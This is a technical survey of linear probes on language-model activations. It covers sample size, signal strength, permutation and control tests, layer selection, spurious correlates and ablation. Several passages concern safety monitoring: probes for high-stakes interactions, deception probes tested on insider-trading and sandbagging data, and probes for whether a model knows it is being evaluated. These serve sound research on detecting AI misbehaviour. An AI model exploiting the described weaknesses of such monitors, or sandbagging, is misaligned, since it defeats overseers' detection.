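Larger models in the Qwen3 family generally needed fewer positive examples for the spam task, though not at every step in size. From the 1.7B to the 14B model, the width grows from 2,048 to 5,120, which cuts the load (examples per dimension) by 60% for the same training set. The larger models probably encode spam more strongly, which would outweigh the effect of the extra dimensions. Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept, and they tested only on emails the model itself had classified correctly when asked. Both make the probe's task easier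 than detecting a behaviour nobody has seen before.

A model's own answer is a useful baseline because it needs no labels. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, probes trained with 100 labels (a load of 0.019 for Gemma 4 31B) were at least as accurate as the model's answer in 8 of 12 combinations of model and topic. With 250 labels, they were at least as accurate in 11 of the 12.

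Predicting whether a hospital patient will die took more labelled examples. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), the model's own answer had an AUROC of 0.846, and a probe needed about 500 patient records to match it. Increasing the number of records from 500 to 4,470 raised the probe's AUROC by only 0.015. A plateau near 0.86 corresponds to a signal strength of about 0.77, so the weak signal limits this probe more than a lack of labels does.

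Monitoring probes often rely on the optimiser for regularisation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained its probes on Llama 3.3 70B with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that can shrink the weights slightly at each step. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used the same optimiser for 1,000 passes through the training data and reported at most mild overfitting on validation data. Picking the best of 100 random starting points for each type of probe lowered the test loss by a median of 0.003, while switching from a linear probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

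### Useful probes at a load of 0.001

The lowest loads come from probes that read every layer at once. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe to predict whether a model would fail a task without an external tool such as a calculator. They joined the last-token activations from all layers into one vector, trained the probe on up to 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. For Llama 3.3 70B, the vector has 663,552 dimensions, so 900 examples give a load of 0.0014. The probe's AUROC was 0.936 with 900 examples and 0.826 with 90.

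With 900 examples, a probe on the middle layer of Qwen3 1.7B has a load of 0.44, and joining all 29 layers reduces this to 0.015. In each of the six models, probes on the joined layers had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the better of the middle-layer and last-layer probes.

Sun and colleagues normally used a penalty of λ = 10,000 for their logistic probes, and reducing it to 1 lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. The Gaussian theory predicts such a small effect at very low loads, where the max-margin and difference-of-means probes have nearly the same accuracy.

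### Which signal strengths fit the curves

The AUROC formula for a difference-of-means probe contains two unknowns, the signal strength s and the effective dimension d_eff. If Φ(z) is the AUROC, the formula becomes

2/z² = 1/s² + (d_eff/s⁴)/n.

Plotting 2/z² against 1/n should therefore give a straight line. Its height at 1/n = 0 gives s, and its slope is d_eff/s⁴, which is roughly the number of examples at which predictions start to be useful.

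For high-stakes probes trained on real conversations, AUROC rose from 0.733 at 10 examples to 0.961 at 590. The line through these two points has a slope of 46 and an intercept of 0.57, so s is about 1.3 and d_eff is about 140. At the five training-set sizes in between, the AUROC predicted from the line is within 0.015 of the measured value. If all 5,376 dimensions had equal variance and s were still 1.3, the AUROC at 80 examples would be about 0.62, but the measured value was 0.90.

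The same calculation works for the tool-need probes. Lines fitted to their results at 90 and 900 examples come within 0.02 of the measurements in between.

| Probe | Dimensions d | Load at largest n | s | d_eff | d_eff/s⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.11 | 1.3 | 140 | 46 |
| Tool need, Qwen3 1.7B | 59,392 | 0.015 | 0.9 | 95 | 125 |
| Tool need, Qwen3 4B | 94,720 | 0.010 | 1.2 | 110 | 53 |
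| Tool need, Llama 3.1 8B | 135,168 | 0.007 | 1.1 | 220 | 138 |
| Tool need, Qwen3 14B | 209,920 | 0.004 | 1.3 | 210 | 75 |
| Tool need, Qwen3 32B | 332,800 | 0.003 | 1.2 | 150 | 64 |
| Tool need, Llama 3.3 70B | 663,552 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 280 | 141 |

These effective dimensions are plausible. In the earlier example of a 4,096-dimensional layer with a power-law spectrum, a well-chosen ridge penalty gave effective dimensions of 95 and 340 for two concepts. Neighbouring layers also share most of their content, because each one only adds an update to the residual stream. So 81 layers joined together have far fewer than 81 times as many independent directions as one layer.

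Wrong labels in the test set could distort this fit, but the low effective dimension is the better explanation for the high-stakes curve. If a share p of balanced test labels is wrong at random, even a perfect probe scores an AUROC of only 1 − p, and the curve flattens as if the signal were weak. A model with 5,376 equal-variance dimensions, s = 3.2 and 4% wrong labels also fits the high-stakes curve to within 0.025. But under that model no probe could score above 0.96, and Checkervarty's probes averaged 0.98 when trained on conversations from the test collections.

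The choice is less clear for the tool-need probes. Equal variance in all 663,552 dimensions, s = 8.3 and 6% wrong labels would fit the Llama 3.3 70B curve about as well as the values in the table. Some label noise is likely, because a model may solve a borderline task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Both explanations give almost the same d_eff/s⁴, so the curves determine this ratio much more reliably than s or d_eff separately.

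Two of Checkervarty's curves for real conversations rise faster than the formula allows. With s and d_eff fixed, z can grow at most in proportion to √n. The instruction-following probe had an AUROC of 0.647 at 30 examples, so the formula allows at most 0.765 at 110, but the measured value was 0.882. The harmful-reply probe's AUROC rose from 0.612 at 10 examples to 0.820 at 30, where the formula allows at most 0.69. This may be because these probes also learn how much weight to give each token. In most of the tests for these two concepts, only the assistant's reply differs between the classes, so a probe that learns to weight the reply more heavily gets a stronger signal as n grows.

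Signal strength alone also does not predict how many synthetic examples a probe needs. Checkervarty tested 118 possible predictors of the half-gain size, most of them measured on the test activations, and none predicted it better than the concept's average did. One predictor was the Fisher ratio, which, much like s², compares the distance between class means with the spread within each class. Its rank correlation with the half-gain size was only −0.18 across the 14 collections. The accuracy formula assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but these probes learned from generated conversations that covered some kinds of test better than others.

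## Tests that separate a learned pattern from fitted noise

The learning curves in the previous section are informative because the probes were tested on new examples. At such low loads, a probe could have fitted random labels on its training set as well as real ones. Researchers use several controls to tell a learned pattern from fitted noise. Each detects a different problem, and one popular control does not test for overfitting.

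### Held-out accuracy and its margin of error

Once training ends, the weights and the cutoff are fixed numbers. The probe then gets each new example right with the same probability p, its true accuracy. If the N test examples are independent of the training set and of each other, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

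The load does not appear in this formula, but the number of test examples matters a great deal.

| Test examples | Standard error at 50% accuracy | 95% interval if the probe scores 90% | Score needed to beat guessing at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 78% to 97% | 64% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 87% to 92% | 54% |

The standard error of AUROC also shrinks with more test examples. For a probe that performs at chance, it falls from about 0.08 with 25 test examples of each class to about 0.026 with 250 of each.

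These intervals describe one trained probe. Another training set of the same size would produce a different probe, and at low loads the two may differ noticeably in accuracy. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the evaluation across random seeds and data splits.

### Shuffled labels

A researcher can also shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it again. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, an unpenalised probe still reaches 100% training accuracy, but its held-out accuracy falls to about 50% for balanced classes.

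A linear map flexible enough to fit any target would still fail on independent test examples, so a good held-out score already rules out that explanation. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) argues otherwise to justify the shuffled-label control, but shuffling is more useful for finding mistakes in the procedure. Suppose a researcher has 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, uses all the labels to pick the 100 dimensions that best separate the classes, and only then runs cross-validation. Even with random labels, the probe would score well over 90%, because the researcher used the test labels to pick the dimensions. If the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats every step, the probe scores just as high, which shows that information from the test labels leaked into training.

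The shuffle has to keep the same label on related examples. Suppose each of 200 prompts has a random label, and a difference-of-means probe trains on 40 tokens from each prompt and is tested on ten others from the same prompts. If the tokens of a prompt share 10% of their noise, that overlap lets the probe get about 90% of the test tokens right in 4,096 dimensions. Shuffling labels token by token lowers the score to 50%, which makes the 90% look like a learned pattern. The score stays at 90% when the labels of whole prompts are shuffled, which shows that it comes from having the same prompts in the training and test sets.

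*Refit the Probe* (2026) keeps related labels together in this way. It trained probes to read a running quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd, from a model at each position in a sequence. The control moved each sequence's entire list of labels to another sequence. This preserves anything a probe could predict from position alone, so the control gives the right chance level even when that level isn't 50%. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes' average accuracy was between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%.

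Shuffling the labels can't show which property a probe has found. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether answers to medical questions were correct. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 over all layers with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe reads correctness rather than spurious structure. The result shows that the labels are related to the activations, but shuffling also breaks the labels' link to topic, difficulty and everything else that accompanies correctness.

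### From shuffles to a p-value

Repeating the shuffle many times shows how well the whole procedure scores when there is nothing to find. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe this as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure. If m shuffles produce b scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

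The formula follows from ranking the real score together with the m shuffled scores. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is effectively another random one, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is (b + 1)/(m + 1). If 3 of 1,000 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 4/1,001, or about 0.004.

Many researchers use b/m instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is dangerous when running many tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them. Likewise, with 200 shuffles at each of 60 independent layers, pure noise has a 26% chance of giving at least one layer a p-value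 of zero.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact if the shuffles are effectively different from one another and from the original labelling. Software usually draws shuffles independently, so repeats are possible and the formula slightly overstates p. With 100 balanced examples, about 10²⁹ labellings are possible, so the overstatement is negligible.

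### Control tasks with recurring words

Control tasks measure how much a probe memorises about things that appear in both the training and test sets, which shuffling the labels of individual examples can't do. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "run" might be tagged as an adverb throughout the training and test sentences.

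A probe can learn these tags only by recognising words and memorising the tag for each. It can do well on held-out sentences because most of their words also occurred in training, but it can only guess the tags of new words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
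|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger neural network were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network could memorise far more. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Training on fewer sentences did improve it, because the probes needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones.

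The control task assigns one random tag to each word, so the points in Cover's count are distinct words rather than tokens. The 71% would look impossible if we counted tokens, because the training set had 950,028 tokens and ELMo's activations have 1,024 dimensions. That is about 930 tokens per dimension, far too many for a linear probe to memorise a separate random tag for each token. If there were two tags and every occurrence of a word had the same activation, a hyperplane could fit random tags for about 2,048 words. With 45 tags, a linear probe can still fit any tags for 1,024 words with linearly independent activations.

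The most common thousand or so words make up well over half of ordinary English text, so the probe can cover most of the text by memorising them, even though it can't memorise the whole vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Memorising is harder in practice because a word's activation changes with its context.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies the method to part-of-speech probes. However, it doesn't transfer automatically to probes that read one activation per prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every prompt is different, no training input recurs in the test set, so held-out control accuracy is about 50% however much the probe can memorise. Selectivity is then held-out accuracy on the real task minus about 50 points.

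The control is informative only if the random labels are assigned to something that recurs, such as a topic or a city name. With 50 topics and 4,096 dimensions, a probe can probably memorise a label for every topic. Putting whole topics in the test set prevents this memorisation from raising its test accuracy.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that selectivity wrongly penalises probes for memorising. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. Pimentel and colleagues would always use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate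 of how much information the activations hold about the labels.

Hewitt and Liang asked a different question, whether high accuracy comes from the model's representation of grammar or from what the probe itself has learned about words. Measuring information alone can't answer it. Pimentel and colleagues prove that a model's activations hold no more information about grammar than the original sentence, provided that different sentences produce different activations. An unlimited probe would therefore reveal something about the language, not the model. They conclude that researchers need a precise definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

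Their results show that a limited training set matters too. In theory, BERT activations contain at least as much information as plain word vectors, because the word can be recovered from the activations. But in 6 of 11 languages, their part-of-speech probes did slightly worse with BERT than with word vectors, which they attribute to finite training data. With a few hundred labels, the most flexible probe may be much less accurate than a less flexible one.

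Another objection is that control accuracy also depends on the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang had seen a similar dependence between layers of ELMo. Their linear probe's control accuracy fell from 71% on the first layer to 65% on the second, while its accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.6 points. They used this to suggest that the first layer's small advantage on real tags might come from word identity being easier to read there. Selectivity is best understood as measuring a probe and a layer together, so it can't rank probes across different models.

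### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. They start with a small block, which costs log₂K bits per label when there are K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predicted probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total cost is

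L = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 50% costs one bit, while one with a probability of 99% costs 0.014 bits. Every label after the first block is a held-out example when its turn comes, so L summarises the whole learning curve.

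On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. On the word-embedding layer below, the probe was less accurate on real tags (93.7%) than on random ones (96.3%), but the real tags still had the shorter code, at 173,000 bits against 302,000. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

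Code length also gives a simple test at any load. If the labels are fair coin tosses and the researcher fixes the procedure in advance, the chance of saving k or more bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, because only a small share of all labellings can have short codes. Sending 100 yes-or-no labels in 80 bits would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. However, overconfident mistakes lengthen the code. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.1%, that label alone takes about ten bits, and unpenalised logistic probes often make such mistakes at low loads.

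### Random directions

Some studies compare their probe with random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use in six language models. Its difference-of-means probe was built from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For Gemma 4 31B, these 32 prompts give a load of 0.006. The test sets contained 100 real user conversations and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

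Comparing the probe with random directions can't detect overfitting, because the random directions weren't fitted to any labels. A probe trained on 32 examples labeled by coin toss would rank those examples perfectly, while a random direction would still score about 0.5 on them, so the gap would look impressive even though the probe had learned nothing. This study's test set protects against overfitting because its prompts come from datasets that weren't used to build the probe.

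A random direction also has an AUROC near 0.5 whether or not the concept is present. With equal variance in 4,096 dimensions and a signal strength of 2, the ideal direction has an AUROC of 0.998, while a random one is typically within 0.02 of 0.5. Averaging over many random directions is even less informative. Reversing a direction changes its AUROC from A to 1 − A, so the average is 0.5 for any dataset.

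If the classes differ along a direction that holds most of the variance, many random directions separate them well, about half of them with the classes reversed, so their scores vary widely. Heidari and colleagues found a narrow spread over ten draws, so it is unlikely that almost any direction would have worked.

A closer control would swap the labels at random within the 16 pairs and recompute the difference of means. The resulting directions come from the same activations and method, so this tests whether the labels matter. There are only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to swap the labels, and a difference-of-means probe takes so little compute that a researcher could try them all.

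In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) changed activations along a probe's direction to see whether the model's judgements shifted. As controls, they made changes of the same size along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

### Choosing the best layer

Testing many layers and reporting the best one raises the score even if there is nothing to find. With 50 test examples, a guessing probe's accuracy has a standard error of 7.1 points. The best of 60 independent guessing probes, one per layer, would on average score about 2.3 standard errors above 50%, or about 66%. There is an 86% chance that at least one layer reaches 64%, which would count as significant in a single test. With 500 test examples, the best of 60 would score only about 55%.

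Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are correlated and the effect is smaller. If 60 layers behave like 10 independent ones, the best scores about 61%. In the medical study, the best layer for shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.557 across 16 combinations of model and writing style, with a maximum of 0.622. These figures are a fairer baseline for the real probes than the all-layer average of 0.488, and the real probes still score well above them.

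*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging demonstration that appeared to find activity in a dead salmon because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. It argues that claims about what happens inside AI models need the same statistical care as brain imaging, and that correcting for multiple tests won't fix all of interpretability's problems.

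Researchers can correct for testing many layers in two ways. The first is to multiply each layer's p-value by the number of layers, but this requires many shuffles of the labels. With 60 layers, a corrected p-value can't reach 0.05 with fewer than 1,199 shuffles per layer. The second is to use the same shuffled labels at every layer and record only the best layer's score for each shuffle. Comparing the real best score with these recorded scores accounts for both the choice of layer and the similarity between layers.

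Nested validation avoids the inflated score. The researcher sets aside an outer test fold and cross-validates within the remaining examples to choose the layer and penalty. They then retrain the chosen probe on all of those remaining examples and score it once on the outer fold. Repeating this for each outer fold gives the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which may differ between folds.

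*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies most of these ideas to 8,192-dimensional activations from 100 prompts that put values in conflict. It uses nested cross-validation to choose the penalty and repeats the entire procedure on 200 shuffles per layer. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which keeps chance at 50% despite the 42 to 58 class split. Because it tests every fourth layer separately, singling out the best layer still requires a correction for that choice. If the correction multiplies each p-value by the number of layers tested, 200 shuffles can give a significant result only when that number is ten or fewer.

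### Splitting by prompt or template

Nested validation still fails unless all tokens from one prompt, all sentences from one template and all translations of one text stay in the same fold. Yu and colleagues wrote short stories about responsibility and blame from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English so that a story could not be in the training set while its translation was in the test set.

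Related test examples also widen the margin of error. If each template supplies M test sentences and the probe's errors within a template have correlation r, the variance of the measured accuracy is multiplied by 1 + (M − 1)r, the same kind of factor that applied to related training tokens. For 500 sentences from 10 templates with r = 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The standard error at 90% accuracy rises from 1.3 to 3.3 points, the same as with 85 independent sentences.

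### A procedure for 100 examples

Suppose a researcher has 50 positive and 50 negative examples from a layer with several thousand dimensions. A separate test set would leave too few examples for training. The following procedure uses every example for both training and testing, but never tests a probe on examples it was trained on.

1. Group the examples by prompt, template or source, and divide the groups into five folds with similar class proportions.
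2. Before looking at any results, choose a few candidate layers and penalties. A difference-of-means probe needs no penalty and is a good first candidate.
3. For each fold, choose the layer and penalty by cross-validation on the other four, again keeping groups together. Do any rescaling or selection of dimensions within the training examples only. Retrain on the four folds and predict the fifth.
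4. Pool the 100 predictions and report accuracy with its standard error, which is about 4 points at 80%. This is approximate because the five probes share much of their training data.
5. Shuffle the labels 1,000 times and repeat steps 3 and 4 each time. If all the examples in a group have the same label, shuffle the labels between groups. Calculate p = (b + 1)/1,001.
6. If the p-value is small, repeat the evaluation with several different divisions into folds to see how much the accuracy varies. Then train the final probe on all 100 examples, using the same method to choose its layer and penalty.

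## When an accurate probe has found something other than the concept

A probe can pass every test in the previous section and still detect the wrong property of the text. Training it on more examples from the same source can even make it rely more on that property.

### Correlates pass the held-out test

Suppose that every dishonest answer in a data set is also longer than the honest ones. Length then predicts the label in the training examples and in any held-out examples from the same data set. In a simple model, each activation is

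x = yη + cκ + z,

where y = ±1 is the label, c = ±1 is the correlate (here, length), and z is noise with variance 1 in every dimension. Let η have length 1 and κ length 2, at right angles to each other, so that the correlate is easier to read than the concept. In the training data c always equals y, so the difference-of-means direction is η + κ plus the usual averaging error. If c is the opposite of y in new data, the two contributions to the score pull against each other, and

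accuracy = Φ((1 − 4)/√(5 + d/n)).

The table gives the results for d = 4,096.

| Training examples | Held-out data, same source | New data, correlate unrelated to label | New data, correlate reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84% | 56% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 55% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 99% | 54% | 9% |

A probe that used η alone would get 84% on all three kinds of data. Adding training examples moves the learned direction closer to η + κ, which raises held-out accuracy but lowers accuracy on the reversed data.

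Training examples that break the correlation help, but a few are not enough for a difference-of-means probe. If the correlate is reversed in 10% of training examples, the probe classifies only 12% of reversed examples correctly, even with unlimited training data. The correlate cancels out of the mean difference when half of the training examples break the correlation.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that classifier probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't causally necessary for it. It compares these probes with a deliberately misaligned one, whose training examples teach it to detect such features instead of the concept.

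Max-margin probes are especially prone to relying on correlates with high variance, because a small weight on such a direction changes the score a lot. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that whitening the activations first can remove this bias, with substantial gains on several benchmarks. The method needs no extra labels and no knowledge of what the correlate is. Without that information, however, it can't distinguish the concept from the correlate, and it could make the problem worse if the concept has the high variance.

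### Transfer to new kinds of data

Testing a probe on data from a different source can expose a correlate that a held-out test misses. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tests them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). To improve transfer, it keeps only some of the principal components of the training activations, in an attempt to exclude those that carry correlates.

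A new source usually differs from the old one in many ways. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) changed only which features occurred together. They generated synthetic activations by using a random matrix to mix 100 features, ten active at a time, into 47 dimensions. The task was to predict whether the strength of feature 1, which ranged from 0 to 1, was above 0.5.

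Whenever feature 1 was active in the training data, the nine features active with it came from features 2 to 50. In the test data, they came from features 51 to 100. So during training, an active feature from 51 to 100 always meant that feature 1 was off. A linear probe can learn to count those features as evidence against feature 1, which is wrong for the test data.

With 1,000 or more training examples, the linear probe got 68% of the new combinations right, compared with 50% for guessing. The load was above 20, so a shortage of examples per dimension can't explain the failure. Sparse coding, a nonlinear method that represents each activation as a sum of a few features, got 88%. In another experiment, with 5,000 training examples and up to 500 features, the probe got 83% and sparse coding got 92%. With thousands of features, sparse coding fell behind the probe because it could no longer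 learn the feature directions. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave it the true directions, its accuracy stayed at about 97%.

This test could not be repeated on a language model because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. On ordinary held-out text, with activations from Gemma 2 2B, the linear probe averaged 95.6% over eight data sets and sparse coding averaged 95.8%. The test therefore shows one way probes can fail, but not how often real probes fail that way.

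In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tested whether probes of a vision model transfer between two visual styles. They drew 10,000 scenes of people and animals in each style, with the same rules for where everything could stand. They then trained probes to read the positions from the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv3-B/16, using 5,000 scenes at a time. The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 in the training style and 0.65 in the other. They had recentred the activations for each style, so the drop comes from the probe's directions and not from a shift in the average. The directions were partly specific to the training style, which a held-out test within that style would not have revealed.

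### Reading the exclusive-or of unrelated features

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If an activation is only the sum of one vector for each feature, no linear probe can read their exclusive-or, for the same reason that no linear probe could sort the city-and-country pairs in the earlier example. But in 2024 Samuel Marks observed that linear probes can often read exclusive-ors in language models, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts.

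Marks used Llama 2 13B, which has 5,120 dimensions, and about 3,000 statements on where cities are, half of them negated. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Probes trained on 80% of the statements could tell almost perfectly whether a new statement had exactly one of two properties, "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation". The model has no obvious use for this combination. The load was only about 0.47, low enough for a probe to fit even random labels, but the held-out score rules out memorised noise.

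A little algebra shows how it can become readable anyway. Code the two features as a = ±1 and b = ±1. The average activation for each of the four cases can always be written as

h(a, b) = h₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·w.

The product ab is −1 exactly when one feature is true and the other false, so w is the direction of the exclusive-or. The vector w is zero only if each feature has the same effect whether or not the other is present. If one feature normally shifts the activation by 20 noise units, and the other changes that shift by 2 units in a new direction, the exclusive-or has a signal strength of 2, which allows 98% accuracy.

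Researchers disagree about whether this means that the model represents the combination. Some think it does so for a purpose. With separate directions for a, b and their exclusive-or, later layers can read any yes-or-no function of the two features linearly, so a model might compute many combinations in case they are useful later. Others think the result is a by-product of interference between features. For example, an attention head that carries information about both features may pass on less about one when the other is present.

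The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Marks repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that chance alone didn't explain the result. Critics replied that a shuffled model lacks the good general features that would produce by-products, and one of them found readable exclusive-ors in small random networks. An attempt to replicate the result with product reviews reached only 75% accuracy. A probe can reach that without reading the exclusive-or, since "at least one is true" gives the right answer in three of the four cases.

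No model can make the exclusive-or of every subset of its features readable by a linear probe. A theorem by Forster implies that this would take at least 2^(N/2) dimensions for N features. With 5,120 dimensions, N can be at most 24, so a model with thousands of features must leave out nearly all the larger combinations.

The combinations matter for probes because a feature that never varies in the training data can still affect the learned direction. If b is always +1, the two classes differ by u + w, and the probe learns that direction. In new data with b = −1, they differ by u − w. The average signed score is then proportional to ‖u‖² − ‖w‖², so the probe fails completely if w is as long as u and is barely affected if w is much shorter. Marks's truth probes generalized well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

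*Compressed Computation* gives a reason why w is usually the weaker direction. In the small network it analyses, neurons that compute "both are true" for many pairs of inputs also make the exclusive-or readable. If each class of neurons counts equally, the weight vector that reads the exclusive-or is about 2.4 times as long as the one that reads a single input. A penalty on squared weights is therefore nearly six times as large for the exclusive-or, which pushes a regularised probe towards the basic feature.

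### Many perpendicular directions for one set of labels

With few training examples, several perpendicular directions can each separate the data, whatever the labels are. When n is at most d, every labelling of n points in d dimensions has at least ⌊d/n⌋ mutually perpendicular separating directions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Finding several such directions therefore does not by itself show that the concept has several dimensions.

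To prove this, we divide the coordinates into ⌊d/n⌋ blocks of n coordinates each, ignoring any left over. Each block has as many weights as there are labels, so an exact fit exists if the points are linearly independent within the block, as they almost surely are when their distribution has a density. (If the points are independent in the full space but not in some block, a random rotation of the coordinates makes them independent in every block.) We set the weights outside the block to zero. The resulting direction gives every training point a score exactly equal to its label, +1 or −1. Directions from different blocks have no nonzero coordinate in common, so their dot product is zero.

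With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, splitting the coordinates into separate blocks of 200 gives 20 perpendicular directions, each with 100% training accuracy on coin-toss labels. Cover's count allows even more directions for typical random labels, because a direction's output needs only the right sign for each example, not an exact value. With 120 coordinates per block, there are 34 blocks, and the chance that all of them separate the labels is at least 92%.

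Finding several perpendicular probes with high held-out accuracy doesn't show that a concept is multi-dimensional. Suppose the concept has a single direction η, with a signal strength of 4 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. A difference-of-means probe trained on 200 examples in one block of 200 coordinates classifies 72% of new examples correctly. Twenty such probes on non-overlapping blocks are all perpendicular, and each performs well above chance because it contains part of η. Adding their weight vectors gives a single probe with over 99% accuracy.

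The squared cosines between η and a set of mutually perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1. Twenty such directions can therefore each have a cosine of up to 0.22 with η, which is enough for 81% accuracy at this signal strength. Perpendicular steering vectors may produce the same behaviour for a similar reason, if each has a component along the direction that causes it.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

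A probe may accurately read a property that the model never uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that broad families of functions of the input are already linearly readable in randomly initialised networks. Kutluozen and colleagues found that probes with a well-chosen penalty explained 66% of the variance in object positions from an untrained copy of DINOv3, compared with 88% for the trained model. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tested whether a transformer solved an arithmetic task by following the steps of a known formula. Probes read the formula's intermediate quantities almost perfectly, but they could already read much of them before training.

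Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a probe's score and the model's next token back to sparse features in Gemma 2 2B. Deleting the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe's score lowered the average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and moved the score by less than 1.

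The split is partly a result of the design, since these deletions left in place every feature that contributed to both the score and the next token. When Palit and colleagues deleted those shared features, the score fell by 66 and the next token changed in 38% of cases. Toxicity could also influence later tokens, which this test doesn't measure.

### Deleting a direction and refitting the probe

A common test for use is ablation: remove the probe's direction from the activations, let the model continue, and measure how much worse it does. With ŵ as the probe's direction scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

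h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

The drop in performance after an ablation can show whether the model needed the concept only if the ablation removed the concept. *Refit the Probe* checks this by training a new probe on the ablated activations.

The main experiments trained five kinds of four-layer network with 128 dimensions on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones was odd or even, combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets were nested. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the new probe came within two percentage points of the original accuracy. On the bracket task, ablating the direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe still predicted the depth perfectly.

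The paper explains this with an activation that stores the label twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the label without error. Whether the model's performance drops depends on which coordinate its later layers read, so measuring the drop doesn't show whether the model needs y.

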